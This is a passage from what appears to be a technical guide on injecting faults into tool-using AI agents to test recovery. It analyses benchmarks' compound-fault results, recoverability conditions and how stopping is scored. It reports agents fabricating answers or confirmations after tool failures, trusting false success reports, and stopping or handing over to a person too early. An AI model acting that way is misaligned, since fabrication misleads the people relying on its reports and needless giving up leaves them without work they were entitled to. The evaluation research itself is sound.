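Injecting a single fault makes the cause of a failure clear. Suppose the London trip succeeds in the clean run and fails in the paired run, and the two runs match until a timeout at call 3. The timeout is then the only difference the experimenter introduced. With two faults, the failure could come from either one or from the combination, and you can't tell which from a single run.

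Single-fault tests can make an agent look more robust than it is, because most workarounds depend on something else working. An agent that switches to the second flight search whenever the first fails will pass every test that breaks one search at a time. Extra calls also add up. If a task takes 12 calls and the budget is 15, the agent can absorb three timeouts that each use one extra call, but not four.

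### Simultaneous, successive and spreading faults

More than one thing can go wrong in a run in three ways:

- Simultaneous faults are present at the same moment. The flight search is down, and so is its substitute.
- Successive independent faults strike at different moments, and neither causes the other. The flight search times out at call 3 and the email service times out at call 12.
- A spreading fault is a single fault whose effects reach later calls. An example is the search that returns flights for the wrong day, which also spoils the ticket and the email.

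A fault that spreads can leave as many wrong entries in the log as several independent faults, but it needs a different repair. Zheng and colleagues checked whether correcting the model's main mistake would have rescued each of 98 failed items from ToolRobustBench. The correction rescued 23 of the 28 items in which one mistake had led to others, but none of the 22 in which the model had made several separate mistakes. The type of item may partly explain the second result, because items with an altered service state require several judgments at once, and no single correction rescued any of them.

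A single fault often spreads, at least when several agents work together. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the messages between language-model agents, for example by dropping or corrupting them. Of 15,882 faults that took effect, 89.4% had a recorded consequence later in the run and 80.2% ended in failure. About one in ten of the runs with a later consequence still succeeded.

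An experimenter can measure how far a failure spreads without adding a second fault. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) describes 23 single-fault scenarios in a six-component test system. Its measures include cascade depth, the number of components the failure reaches.

### Pairs of alterations in ToolRobustBench

Zheng and colleagues also tested two alterations at once, at the medium and heavy levels they had built for single alterations. They chose five pairs.

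| One alteration | The other alteration |
|---|---|
| Vaguer tool descriptions | Distracting details in the user's request |
| Tools that look alike | Competing candidates in the tool's result |
| An unfamiliar tool name | An unavailable service or a timeout |
| A contradiction in the user's request | Competing candidates in the tool's result |
| Missing details in the user's request | Stale or conflicting results from repeated attempts |

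Seven models answered 16 items for each pair at each level, which makes 70 cells and 1,120 items. At the medium level, average success was 0.448 with both alterations together, 0.621 with the harder one alone, and 0.754 for the average of the two applied separately. At the heavy level, the three figures were 0.200, 0.292 and 0.507.

The pairs are narrower than the word "compound" suggests, because none contains two tool faults. Each item needs only one tool call, and only the last four pairs include a fault in that call. In those four, the other alteration changes what the model reads before the call.

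Zheng and colleagues left out many pairs that would have contained two alterations. One kind of alteration corrupts a tool's result, but another may replace that result with an error message, leaving nothing to corrupt. The two conflict because they apply to the same call. In a longer run, faults can occur at separate calls, so the hotel tool can report a wrong price at call 6 and the payment can time out at call 9.

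They also left out pairs with no interpretable extra mechanism and pairs on which models approached zero, which can't be used to distinguish between models. The 0.448 therefore describes only the five selected pairs, and some of the most damaging combinations may be among those left out.

In two cases, agents scored higher with two alterations combined than with the harder one alone. The difference was 0.114 for vaguer tool descriptions with a distracting request at the heavy level, and 0.077 for missing details with conflicting attempts at the medium level. Zheng and colleagues do not read these differences as real gains. They suggest that the harder alteration may already have lowered success so much that the second could do little further harm, or that the combination made the problem more obvious.

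Chance could also explain the two reversals, which amount to about 13 and 9 items out of 112 per level for each pair. The tasks in the pairs may have been slightly easier too, since each model had 48 items per level for the single alterations and 16 for the pairs.

### Whether the two alterations make each other worse

Zheng and colleagues conclude that combined alterations often produce harmful interactions that the results for single alterations can't predict. But two alterations together should usually be harder than the harder one alone, even if they don't interact. If one fault spoils 20% of runs and an unrelated fault spoils 30%, then 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of runs survive both, compared with 70% for the harder fault alone.

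A fairer comparison is with the success rate expected if the two faults act independently. Suppose the clean success rate is s, and the rates with each fault alone are a and b. The first fault leaves a share a/s of the clean successes intact and the second leaves b/s. If the faults act independently, the success rate with both is

s × (a/s) × (b/s) = ab/s.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of the expected rate with both alterations. At the medium level, the harder alteration scored 0.621 and the two averaged 0.754, so the easier one scored 2 × 0.754 − 0.621 = 0.887. The clean rate was 0.979, so the expected rate is 0.621 × 0.887 / 0.979, or about 0.56. At the heavy level, the harder alteration scored 0.292 and the easier one 0.722, so the expected rate is 0.292 × 0.722 / 0.979, or about 0.22.

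Other assumptions give different expected rates. The table includes the rate expected if the losses from the two alterations add up, which is a + b − s.

| Assumption | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| The pair is as hard as the average of the two | 0.754 | 0.507 |
| The easier alteration adds nothing to the harder one | 0.621 | 0.292 |
| The two act independently | about 0.56 | about 0.22 |
| The two losses add up | about 0.53 | about 0.04 |
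| Measured success | 0.448 | 0.200 |

At the medium level, measured success is below every expected rate, so the conclusion that the alterations make each other worse holds for every baseline. At the heavy level, the conclusion depends on the baseline. Success with the pair is far below the average of the two alterations' separate rates, somewhat below the rate for the harder one, about what independence predicts, and much higher than if the losses added up. Zheng and colleagues stress the gap to the average, which is almost the same at both levels (0.306 and 0.307). The gap to the rate expected under independence is about 0.11 at the medium level and less than 0.02 at the heavy one.

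This arithmetic is approximate, because a product of averages is not the average of the products. Suppose the two single-fault scores are 0.1 and 0.9 in one cell and 0.5 and 0.55 in another. The product of the averages is 0.22, but the average of the products is 0.18. If the scores are instead 0.1 and 0.5 in one cell and 0.5 and 0.95 in the other, the product of the averages is still 0.22, but the average of the products is 0.26. An error of 0.04 in either direction would exceed the heavy gap but leave most of the medium one. Someone with the raw records could avoid this error by calculating the expected rate in each of the 70 cells and then averaging.

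Independence is also a debatable standard, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent completes half the tasks under either fault or both, and fails the other half under either fault. Success is then 50% under each fault alone and 50% under both together, while the formula predicts 25%. Because this overlap raises measured success above the independent rate, it could have cancelled out a real harmful interaction in the heavy result. Repeating each task several times under each single fault would let the experimenter calculate the expected rate task by task.

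The worst pairs suggest how faults might interact. Zheng and colleagues found the strongest negative effects when competing candidates in a tool's result were paired with look-alike tools or a contradictory request. In the London trip, the hotel tool might return two prices for the same room, one for Tuesday and one for Wednesday. An agent that knows the dates can pick the right price, but if the user has also given two different dates, the agent no longer has the information it needs to choose.

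### Several errors in ordinary runs

Agents also make several errors in one run without injected faults. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 runs of agents that used websites and desktop programs. Language models marked the errors, and researchers checked every mark. The runs contained 1,403 errors, and the agents fixed 725 of them on their own.

Among 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs in which they fixed every error, 18.0% of those in which they fixed only some, and 20.6% of those in which they fixed none. Fixing some errors was no better, on average, than fixing none. If this holds for injected faults, an experimenter who counts recoveries per fault could report a respectable recovery rate for an agent that finishes few tasks.

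The three groups differ in more than recovery. A run in which the agent fixed only some errors must have had at least two, while a run in which it fixed none may have had just one. Harder tasks probably also produce more errors. Recovery and completion are partly linked by definition, since an agent can't finish a task without dealing with every error that would have prevented it from finishing. Some errors were harmless, because the agents in the 20.6% completed their tasks without fixing anything.

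Duan and colleagues also asked whether recovering from one error helps an agent recover from later ones. They paired each error the agent had fixed with every later error in the same run, which gave 613 pairs.

| Later error | Pairs | Agent fixed the later error | Later fix took no more steps than the earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as the earlier one | 200 | 76.0% | 79.4% |
| Different type | 413 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

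They conclude that experience helps with errors of the same type, for example by giving the agent a correction it can reuse. That may be true, but the pairs would look similar without any learning. Every pair starts with an error that the agent fixed, so the same-type pairs mostly contain errors that are easy for this agent to fix. An agent that typed into the wrong field and corrected itself once can probably do so again, whether or not it learned anything.

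The typical fix took two or three steps, so many pairs must have been ties, which count as "no more steps". Even without learning, more than half of the later fixes would therefore take no more steps than the earlier ones. The 52.5% for different fault types suggests no gain in speed, and perhaps a small loss.

A fault-injection experiment could answer the question more directly by putting the same timeout early and late in some runs and only late in others, then comparing how agents handle the late timeout.

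Guan, Yin and Shen (2026), in *ParaRecover*, built a benchmark with two levels that separate recent errors from accumulated ones. Each of its 10,626 instances gives the model a partly executed plan that contains errors, and the model must diagnose them and write a revised plan. At Level 1, the error comes from the previous round. At Level 2, several errors exist at once or an old error has spread through later rounds. Some instances come from real runs, and the researchers made the others by injecting 14 types of error into correct ones.

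They scored each response on 15 criteria covering the structure of the new plan, the diagnosis and the quality of the repair. A language model judged 13 of these. They also checked whether the task finished within a step limit after the agent adopted the plan.

| Model | Plan score, Level 1 | Plan score, Level 2 | Tasks finished, Level 1 | Tasks finished, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 41.98 | 36.90 | 89.32% | 88.84% |
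| GPT-4o | 51.45 | 44.74 | 92.21% | 91.50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.24 | 59.20 | 92.61% | 91.84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.23 | 66.85 | 94.78% | 94.05% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 68.29 | 66.50 | 94.13% | 93.01% |

All 17 model configurations did worse at Level 2, but the share of tasks finished never fell by more than 1.5 points. The extra errors mostly made runs longer. For Qwen3-8B, the share of tasks finished fell from 91.84% to 91.37%, while an efficiency score, which compares the rounds the agent used with the fewest possible, fell from 36.50 to 30.21 out of 100. With a tighter step limit, some of the longer runs would presumably have failed, so an experimenter who adds faults without considering the step limit may see almost no effect on task completion.

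Both the number of errors and their age change between Level 1 and Level 2, so comparing them can't show which makes Level 2 harder. The drop in score also varies by model. When a needed tool call was missing, GPT-4o mini's plan-structure score fell from 54.35 at Level 1 to 32.36 at Level 2, while DeepSeek-V4-flash's fell from 81.34 to 75.86.

### Choosing which faults to combine

Testing every combination is rarely possible. The London trip has 12 calls, and the second flight search and a lookup for the airline booking bring the number of places for a fault to 14, which makes 91 pairs of places. With four kinds of fault at each place (explicit or silent, transient or permanent), there are 1,456 pairs of faults, and each needs several runs.

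Most pairs of faults would probably be uninformative. If the calendar times out once and the email service times out once, the agent retries each, and the two faults share only the step budget. Pairs are more informative when one fault removes the usual workaround for the other.

In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a protective layer that sits between an agent and a set of medical records. Like verify-before-retry, it looks up the existing records and resends a timed-out request only if no new record has appeared. When the only fault was a timeout after the record had been created, this layer produced no duplicate records in 60 cases for any of nine model configurations.

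The researchers then added a second fault, which hid the new record from the next lookup. All four models they tested with the layer failed in all 60 cases, because the layer used the result of that lookup to determine whether to resend, and the result was now wrong. By contrast, the layer still improved the results of three of the four models when Zhan and colleagues repeated the same fault up to three times or combined several of their standard faults, so which faults they combined evidently mattered more than how many.

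Lineage-driven fault injection is a systematic way to find such pairs. Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein introduced it in 2015 for distributed systems, in which many computers work together over a network. *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (2019) explains the idea behind it: a system tolerates faults because it has redundant ways to reach the same outcome. The method works backwards from a success:

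1. The tester takes a run that succeeded and traces which results the outcome depended on. This trace is its lineage.
2. A program turns the lineage into a logical formula and solves it for sets of faults that could have prevented the outcome.
3. The tester injects one of these sets. If the system still succeeds, the new run reveals another route, which goes into the formula for the next round.

*Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the target as the minimal combinations of faults that can affect the output. Adding a third fault to a pair that already breaks the system would reveal little.

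For the London trip, the agent needs a list of flights, which can come from either search tool. It also needs to know whether the payment went through, which it can learn from the confirmation or from the lookup. In logical form, it needs

(search 1 or search 2) and (confirmation or lookup).

These four sources make six pairs. Faults in both searches, or in both sources of payment information, remove every route to something the agent needs. Each of the other four pairs leaves one search and one source of payment information working.

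Permanent faults on both searches would make the trip impossible for any agent, so the experimenter should weaken one fault in each pair enough to leave a route.

| Fault | Usual workaround | Added fault | Remaining route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first flight search is down for the whole run | Use the second search | The second search times out once | Retry the second search |
| The payment confirmation is lost | Look up the booking | The lookup shows nothing for a minute | Wait, then look again |

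Each of these pairs tests something that neither fault tests alone. In the first, the agent has to give up on one tool and keep trying the other, although both return errors.

The method fits agents less well than it fits conventional software. One successful run shows only the route the model took that time, so the tester has to collect lineage from several runs. The model may also have routes that no log records, such as using a rough exchange rate from memory instead of calling the converter. Because the method searches for damaging pairs, the recovery rate on those pairs describes an agent near its worst. To estimate how often trips succeed on an ordinary day, an experimenter needs to inject faults at the rates at which real services fail.

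### Running the pair in both orders

If a timeout followed by a wrong price does more harm than expected, the cause could be the combination or the order. An order-swapped control, which injects the wrong price first and the timeout second, helps separate the two. ToolRobustBench can't include this control for most of its pairs, because the user's request always comes before the tool's result.

The task in which the agent reads the prices of eight hotels and books the cheapest suits this control because every price call uses the same tool. The experimenter can make one hotel's price call time out, multiply the cheapest hotel's price by ten, and reorder the list to put either fault first. The design has seven conditions: the clean run, each fault alone in each position, and both faults together in each order.

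Each order needs its own expected rate, calculated from the single faults in the positions they hold in that order. Suppose 90% of clean runs succeed and the single faults give these invented results:

| Fault alone | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 72% | 63% |
| Wrong price | 81% | 45% |

If the faults act independently, the success rate should be 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.90 = 36% when the timeout comes first, and 0.81 × 0.63 / 0.90, or about 57%, when the wrong price comes first. An experiment that measured these rates would show effects of position but no interaction. But an experimenter who first averaged each fault over its two positions would expect 47% in both orders, and would wrongly conclude that the faults make each other worse when the timeout comes first and better when the wrong price comes first.

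When a run has two planned faults, the first can also stop the second from firing. Suppose the first fault ends 30 of 100 runs before the second can fire, and 42 of the other 70 succeed. The success rate is 42% over all runs but 60% over the runs in which both faults fired, because the 60% leaves out the runs that the first fault ended. Zhan and colleagues avoid this by keeping every planned fault in the denominator and recording separately which ones fired.

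They also found that a protective layer can use up a fault before the agent meets it. A one-time service error could hit the layer's own preliminary lookup and leave the agent's real request unaffected. When they tied the error to that request instead, the layer went from helping GPT-OSS-20B to lowering its success by 2.75 points. When two faults are injected together, the same problem could leave the agent facing only one, so the log should record which call each fault hit as well as whether it fired.

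## Keeping the task solvable after the fault

A second fault can remove the last remaining way to reach the goal, and so can a single badly placed fault. Careful and careless agents then both fail, so the recovery rate does not distinguish them.

### What makes a fault recoverable

A fault is recoverable when four conditions hold. The last applies only to silent faults.

| Condition | A fault that breaks it | What happens to a sound agent |
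|---|---|---|
| A working route remains | Both flight searches are down for the whole run | It tries both and cannot book |
| The outside state is not ruined | A wrong date leads to a non-refundable ticket, and a second ticket would take the trip over 900 euros | It finds the mistake but cannot afford the right flight |
| Enough steps are left | With 15 calls in total, the wrong date comes to light after call 11 | It runs out of calls partway through the repair |
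| Something the agent can see reveals the error | The hotel tool reports 114 pounds instead of 120, and the booking page also shows 114 | It emails a wrong total |

Unrecoverable faults lower every agent's measured recovery rate and shrink the gaps between agents. If a share u of the faults is unrecoverable and an agent recovers from a share R of the rest, its measured rate is (1 − u) × R. With u at 30%, an agent that recovers from 90% of recoverable faults scores 63%, and one that recovers from 60% scores 42%, so the gap between them is 21 points instead of 30.

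### Deciding in advance which response will work

When faults are random, a retry succeeds or fails by chance, so an agent that retries blindly can look robust and one that retries sensibly can look bad. Chen and colleagues designed BENCH2ROBUST to remove this ambiguity by assigning each run to one of three scenarios.

| Scenario | What the injection layer blocks for the whole run | Response that fits |
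|---|---|---|
| The original path works | Nothing | Retry |
| A switch is needed | One of two or more equivalent tools | Use another tool |
| Nothing works | Every tool that could complete the task | Stop and hand over to a person |

The researchers added five tools to the original 16 so that their retail tasks would have enough equivalent tools. For example, one new tool finds a product by name, while the original needs an identifier.

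Random faults continue alongside the blocking. For each call, the layer follows these rules:

1. If the tool is blocked, it returns a blocked response and does not run the call.
2. Otherwise it draws at random. The call is undisturbed with probability 0.6 and suffers one of nine faults with probability 0.4.
3. It stops adding random faults after five in one run, and after two in a row on the same tool.

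Blocked calls do not count towards either limit. If they did, an agent that called a blocked tool twice would find it working on the third call, and the scenario that requires a switch would reward retrying instead. In the first scenario, the limits ensure that a tool with only random faults works by the third call. Explicit faults make up 26 of the 40 percentage points, so without a limit a working tool would return three errors in a row about 1.8% of the time (0.26³) and look exactly like a blocked one.

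The layer chooses at random which equivalent tool to block. An agent that starts with the unblocked one never needs to switch, so some successful runs in the second scenario probably involve no recovery. ToolMaze avoids this by breaking whichever tool in the group the agent tries first.

BENCH2ROBUST protects the outside state by never running a call that meets a block or an explicit fault, so a retry can't charge a card twice. This is a simplification, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not simulate requests that fail after taking partial effect. After a silent fault, repeating the call runs it a second time. This helps the agent with a lookup, since two readings that disagree show that something is wrong, but with a payment it could mean paying twice.

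### When a retry works half the time

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) leaves the success of a retry to chance. The agents use real files, databases and a local web server. Each of the 30 tasks needs two to seven tool calls and has an alternative route that the researchers designed. The 20-step budget leaves at least 13 steps to spare. Four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) attempted the tasks under nine types of fault, for 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

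Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are transient. Each retry succeeds with probability 0.5, so a transient fault has cleared after k retries with probability 1 − 0.5^k. The other six faults never clear. The table compares the transient faults with BENCH2ROBUST and gives the chance of at least one undisturbed result after a first failure.

| Retries | Transient fault, Kaynar and colleagues | Random fault, Chen and colleagues | Fault that never clears |
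|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 100% | 0% |

If each retry independently has a 50% chance of getting past a transient fault, an agent that gives up after two retries gets past 75% of these faults, and one that retries a third time gets past 87.5%. The second agent seems 12.5 points better at recovering, although the only difference may be a retry limit in its prompt. An agent can also behave identically in two runs and succeed in only one.

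Persistence has the opposite effect on faults that never clear. With these faults, agents that repeated the same visibly failing call three or more times gave the right answer in 10.9% of 129 runs, compared with 45.1% of 1,322 runs for agents that repeated it at most once. Some of this gap is probably selection, since an agent that sees another route has less reason to keep retrying. But the mix of transient and permanent faults clearly affects whether habitual retrying looks like skill. To measure judgment, an experimenter can fix the number of failures, for example by making every transient fault last exactly two calls.

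The designed routes seem to have helped with most persistent faults. Agents answered correctly in 58.6% of runs with a "not found" error, about as often as in runs with a timeout (60.0%). When the operating system denied permission to read a file, they answered correctly in only 6.6% of runs.

The experiment's rules barred agents from changing the file's permissions themselves. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that rule on the same 24 tasks, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. The designed recovery route was supposed to exist under both rules, so DeepSeek-V4 either rarely found it or could not use it. The 9.7% recovery rate therefore reflects the permitted actions at least as much as the model, and experimenters still need to show that a designed route works.

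### Evidence in time, too late or never

A working route helps an agent little if the agent has no reason to look for it. Kaynar and colleagues isolated this effect by holding the injection point, the tool and the fault's duration constant and changing only what the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Correct | False answer | Reported that it had no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no warning | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
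| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A refusal | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents did 18.5 points better after a refusal that withheld all the data than after receiving part of the data. In one example from the main experiment, an agent received half of the rows in a sales table and reported a total of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The researchers call such answers fabrications, which is a little harsh, since the agent added up the figures it had received.

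*SSCBench* examines whether an agent had the information to avoid a mistake like this. Its authors used customer-service tasks from an online shop and an airline, and injected four silent faults:

- an airline record shows a return date before the outbound flight;
- a record gives the wrong type of payment, next to an identifier that points to the right type;
- an order lists the wrong variant of a product, which the agent can check against the product catalogue;
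- a request to change a reservation has no effect, but the tool reports success.

The researchers admitted a case only after recording a legal continuation of the faulted run in which contradicting evidence arrived before the agent first used the false information. The continuation could use only the tools, permissions and information that an agent would have at that point. This gave 120 cases, 30 for each fault. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then produced 1,191 faulted runs. Each model attempted only cases whose fault-free version it had solved.

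For each run, the researchers recorded when valid evidence against the fault appeared, when the agent first used the affected fact, and whether it relied on the false value. In a check of 120 runs, their automatic labels for the timing of evidence matched human judgments in 66 of 70 applicable cases. The table gives the results for the reservation change that never happened, using each model's first run on each case.

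| Contradicting evidence appeared | Runs | Agent relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent used the report | 57 | 17 |
| After the agent used the report | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

The agent was misled in 101 of 141 runs, but it had seen evidence by then in only 17 of them. In the other 84, it had not looked in time. The overall figure therefore doesn't show that agents usually ignore evidence. Failing to look in time is a different weakness and needs a different remedy.

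All of these cases had passed the admission test, so the evidence was always available, but whether an agent saw it depended on the calls it made. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the evidence in any of its 30, and GPT-5.6 Terra saw it too late in 20 of 25. The fourth condition should therefore require only that the evidence is available, because the test is still fair when an agent fails by never looking.

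The interface also affects whether agents check the reservation. In 115 matched pairs of runs, the researchers removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation back. Runs in which evidence arrived in time fell from 54 to zero, and runs in which the agent relied on the false report rose from 76 to 115. The researchers also deliberately broke the fourth condition by making the reservation record agree with the false report. Agents then relied on the report in all 56 pairs, compared with 47 when the record contradicted it.

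Agents can miss a fault even when the evidence is visible. The impossible return date appeared next to the outbound date in the same response, and agents accepted it in all 149 runs. Such a fault is recoverable, but it can't distinguish between agents if all of them miss it.

Whether late evidence still allows a repair depends on the outside state. On the London trip, an agent that has emailed the wrong hotel price can send a correction, but one that has bought a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day can only report the mistake. In 26 of the 27 late cases in the table, the agent no longer maintained the false claim at the end of the run. *SSCBench* therefore treats preventing an error, withdrawing a claim and repairing the outside state as three separate outcomes.

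### None, one or several substitutes

ToolMaze varies how many routes a task offers, with 100 tasks at each of four levels. The first level has no substitutes, the second has a substitute for a single step, the third has two interchangeable sequences of several calls, and the fourth combines these kinds of alternatives. Averaged over all models and fault types, recovery was best at the second level.

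Their explanation is that tasks without a substitute have a single point of failure, while many branches make the search too large for the models. The detailed results support only part of this explanation. The table averages the published recovery rates of the six open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the standard prompt.

| | No substitute | Substitute for one step | Substitute sequence | Several branches |
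|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average route length, in calls | 5.3 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 11.0 |
| Valid routes per task | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Recovery from explicit transient faults | 70% | 68% | 81% | 61% |
| Recovery from explicit permanent faults | 11% | 55% | 25% | 22% |

The single-step substitute made a large difference only when the fault was permanent, since a retry clears a transient fault with or without a substitute. Its advantage over the substitute sequence more likely comes from the shorter detour than from the number of routes, which averages two at both levels. On the London trip, replacing one flight search with another takes one call. Replacing the payment tool with a voucher purchase, a balance check and a redemption would take three, and the agent would have to plan them together.

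The levels also differ in ways unrelated to substitutes. For tasks without a substitute, the generator was instructed to make later steps or the final result use each step's output. For the second level, it was instructed not to force this, so fewer steps may depend on the broken tool. Tasks at the fourth level are about twice as long and can contain a fault in each branch.

Extra tools also helped in BENCH2ROBUST, though it's unclear by how much. On 402 held-out tasks, the original Qwen3-4B model succeeded under faults 20.1% of the time with the standard tools and 31.9% with five more. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, the rates were 23.2% and 26.4%. The added tools also changed which paths the layer could block, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having a substitute.

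### When stopping is the right answer

An experimenter can deliberately make the task unsolvable to test whether the agent notices. This is useful because any claim of success is false. But the score then depends on how much credit the agent gets for stopping.

A permanent fault makes a task impossible when the task offers no substitute for what failed. Zhu and colleagues count an agent as having both recovered and succeeded on such a task if it stops, reports the problem and doesn't attempt the later steps. In one published example, a model recognised that the data was corrupt but called a later tool anyway, and failed. The 11% in the table above therefore measures justified stopping, while the other rates for permanent faults mostly measure rerouting.

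Chen and colleagues use unsolvable runs in training but do not score them. The benchmarks they build on give no credit for correct stopping, and they feared that rewarding it would teach the model to stop too early. The original Qwen3-4B already stopped too early at times. In one retail task, it handed the customer over to a person after a single failed order lookup, although it could still have completed the last request. During training, the share of runs that ended in a handover rose from 23.7% to 33.3% after the researchers introduced unsolvable runs, but they do not claim that these handovers were correct.

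Suppose a benchmark has ToolMaze's proportions, with three solvable tasks for every unsolvable one, and two invented agents face permanent faults.

| | Persistent agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers on solvable tasks | 50% | 40% |
| Stops correctly on unsolvable tasks | 10% | 85% |
| Score if correct stopping counts | 40% | 51% |
| Score on solvable tasks only | 50% | 40% |

The cautious agent scores higher if correct stopping counts as success, and the persistent agent does if only solvable tasks are included. Both methods are reasonable, but the first can reward an agent for giving up easily, and the second misses cases where an agent claims to have made an impossible booking.

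ToolMaze's longer prompt, which includes an instruction to stop when no tool works, raised recovery from permanent explicit faults from 11% to 29% on tasks without a substitute for the seven models in the earlier table. At the other levels, it raised recovery by no more than about five points. GPT-5.5's recovery rate rose from about 19% to 86% on the unsolvable tasks but fell from 11% to 5% on tasks with a substitute sequence. It may have stopped in some runs where it could still have completed the task.

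Kaynar and colleagues take a third approach. Every task in their study is meant to be solvable, so they never count stopping as recovery, but they separate an honest report of failure from a false answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly in 62.9% of runs and falsely in 19.0%, while DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 67.6% and falsely in 5.5%. An honest report that the agent found no flight lets a traveller book one, instead of discovering at the airport that the confirmation was invented.

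An experimenter who includes unsolvable runs should report three rates: recovery on solvable tasks, stopping on solvable tasks, and correct stopping on unsolvable ones. The fault should look the same in both kinds of task when it fires. Otherwise the agent can use the error message to tell them apart, without checking for another route. The experimenter must also decide beforehand what a correct stop includes. If the London trip's only payment tool is permanently down at call 9, the agent should say that the payment failed, release the seat it held at call 8 if a tool allows it, and not email an itinerary.

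## Checking that a successful path still exists

An experimenter has to know which tasks can still be completed after the fault, both to give credit for stopping when a task is impossible and to count recoveries when it is not. Planning a route is not enough, because the agent may lack a tool the route needs, as may have happened with three of the partial changes in UndoBench, or the rules may forbid one of its steps. The table lists three ways to check, from strongest to weakest.

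| Method | If it finds a path | If it finds none | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every path | A path exists, and the list gives its length | No path exists among the tools as described | A full description of how the tools behave and which can replace which |
| Run a scripted recovery | That path works with the fault switched on | The script may be wrong | One script for each task and fault |
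| Look for a success by any agent | The path that agent took works | Very little | Many runs with several models |

### Listing every path

In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues construct the paths first and write the user's request last:

1. A language model picks tools that fit together and arranges them in a graph. Each node is a tool call, and each arrow means that one call uses another's output. Checks confirm that the graph has no loops and has the intended shape, and a second language model looks for links that make no sense, such as weather data going into a stock-price lookup.
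2. The pipeline finds the tools, or short sequences of tools, that can replace one another, and lists every valid way through the graph. It removes redundant loops and needlessly long chains, and makes the shortest remaining path the default.
3. A language model turns the graph into a request in ordinary language.
4. Another language model, which sees only the request, works out which tools the task needs and how they depend on each other. The task stays in the benchmark only if this reconstruction matches the original graph.

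The reverse check in step 4 matters because if a request omits a step, the listed paths would describe a different task. The check compares tools and their dependencies, so a request that omits a detail such as an account number might still pass.

Suppose the London trip offers two flight searches and two currency converters, so the graph has four paths. If the first search is down for the whole run, two paths remain, and the shortest recovery takes 13 calls, counting the failed one, which is within the budget of 20. Listing the paths also shows, before any model runs, which faults would make the task impossible, such as an outage of both searches.

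The list also gives the minimum number of calls that could complete the task after the fault, which ToolMaze uses to score efficiency. An agent that uses four calls when three would be enough has a recovery cost of 1 − 3/4 = 0.25, and an agent that fails has a recovery cost of 1.

A listed path is useful only if the fault leaves it open, which is another reason to allow only one fault per group of interchangeable tools, as ToolMaze does. When the substitute is a sequence of calls, ToolMaze's task-building instructions specify sequences that don't end in the same tools, because one broken tool could otherwise block both paths. The longest default path has 15 calls and the agent may take 25 steps, which should leave room for a detour.

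The set of recovery paths that Zhu and colleagues call "provably complete" is complete only for the substitutes they identified. Their 270 tools form 126 groups of alternatives, but an agent might find a route outside these groups, for example by looking up an exchange rate and multiplying when the currency converter is down. Missing such a route doesn't matter for a task with a listed path, because the task is solvable anyway. It matters for the tasks that ToolMaze treats as impossible, where the agent is supposed to stop after a permanent fault. An agent that finished one of these tasks by an unlisted route would presumably be scored as a failure.

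The guarantee also depends on the tools being simulations. Each one looks up its answer in a fixed table, so the same valid request gives the same result. The exceptions are a few tools that keep some state, such as a calendar that stops offering a time slot once the agent has booked it. With a real airline, the seats found by the second search could sell out between the check and the run.

Enumeration can show that a successful path exists without showing that an agent can notice a silent fault. To make silent faults noticeable, ToolMaze relies on its instructions to the language model that writes the false results. They require each error to be detectable by common sense or basic logic alone. The instructions partly conflict, because one type of fault leaves out required fields while a general rule requires the same fields as the original output. The model can satisfy both only by keeping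 the fields and leaving them empty.

One working path is enough for most experiments, and listing every path takes more work as tasks grow. ToolMaze's most complex tasks have six valid paths on average, but a task with ten steps and two tools for each would have 1,024, even if the agent always took the steps in the same order.

### Running a known recovery

A scripted recovery is a fixed sequence of calls that a program runs with the fault switched on. If the scoring program passes the result, the task is solvable. Unlike a list of paths, the script tests the injection layer, the tools and the scoring together, and it works with both real and simulated services. For the London trip with a lost payment confirmation, the script would make calls 1 to 9, receive the timeout, look up the booking, find the ticket and continue from call 10. That takes 13 calls.

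The script has to work under the agent's conditions. If it can delete a lock file and the agent can't, its success doesn't show that the agent could complete the task. It should also pass the full scoring rule, not just repair the damage. Whoever writes the script knows where the fault is, so for a silent fault the script must also show where the agent could have seen the evidence. The closest published example of such a check is the admission test in *SSCBench*, which required a legal continuation of the faulted run in which the evidence arrived in time.

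Running a script without the fault shows that the original task works, but not that an altered version still contains the information needed to answer it. Zheng and colleagues ran this check for ToolRobustBench, where a program made the correct call for every candidate task and kept only the tasks that gave the expected result.

Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, offers faults for which such scripts would be short. (This is Sachin Gupta, not the author of ReliabilityBench.) The agents work in an isolated copy of GitLab, a program for managing software projects. They read some files, create exactly one issue with text that the prompt supplies, write a report, check the result and return a short structured reply. The main study used these five faults:

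| Fault | What gets past it |
|---|---|
| GitLab refuses to create an issue for one second | Wait and retry |
| GitLab refuses changes for five seconds | Wait and retry |
| A forged result claims that the agent's check succeeded | Run a real check |
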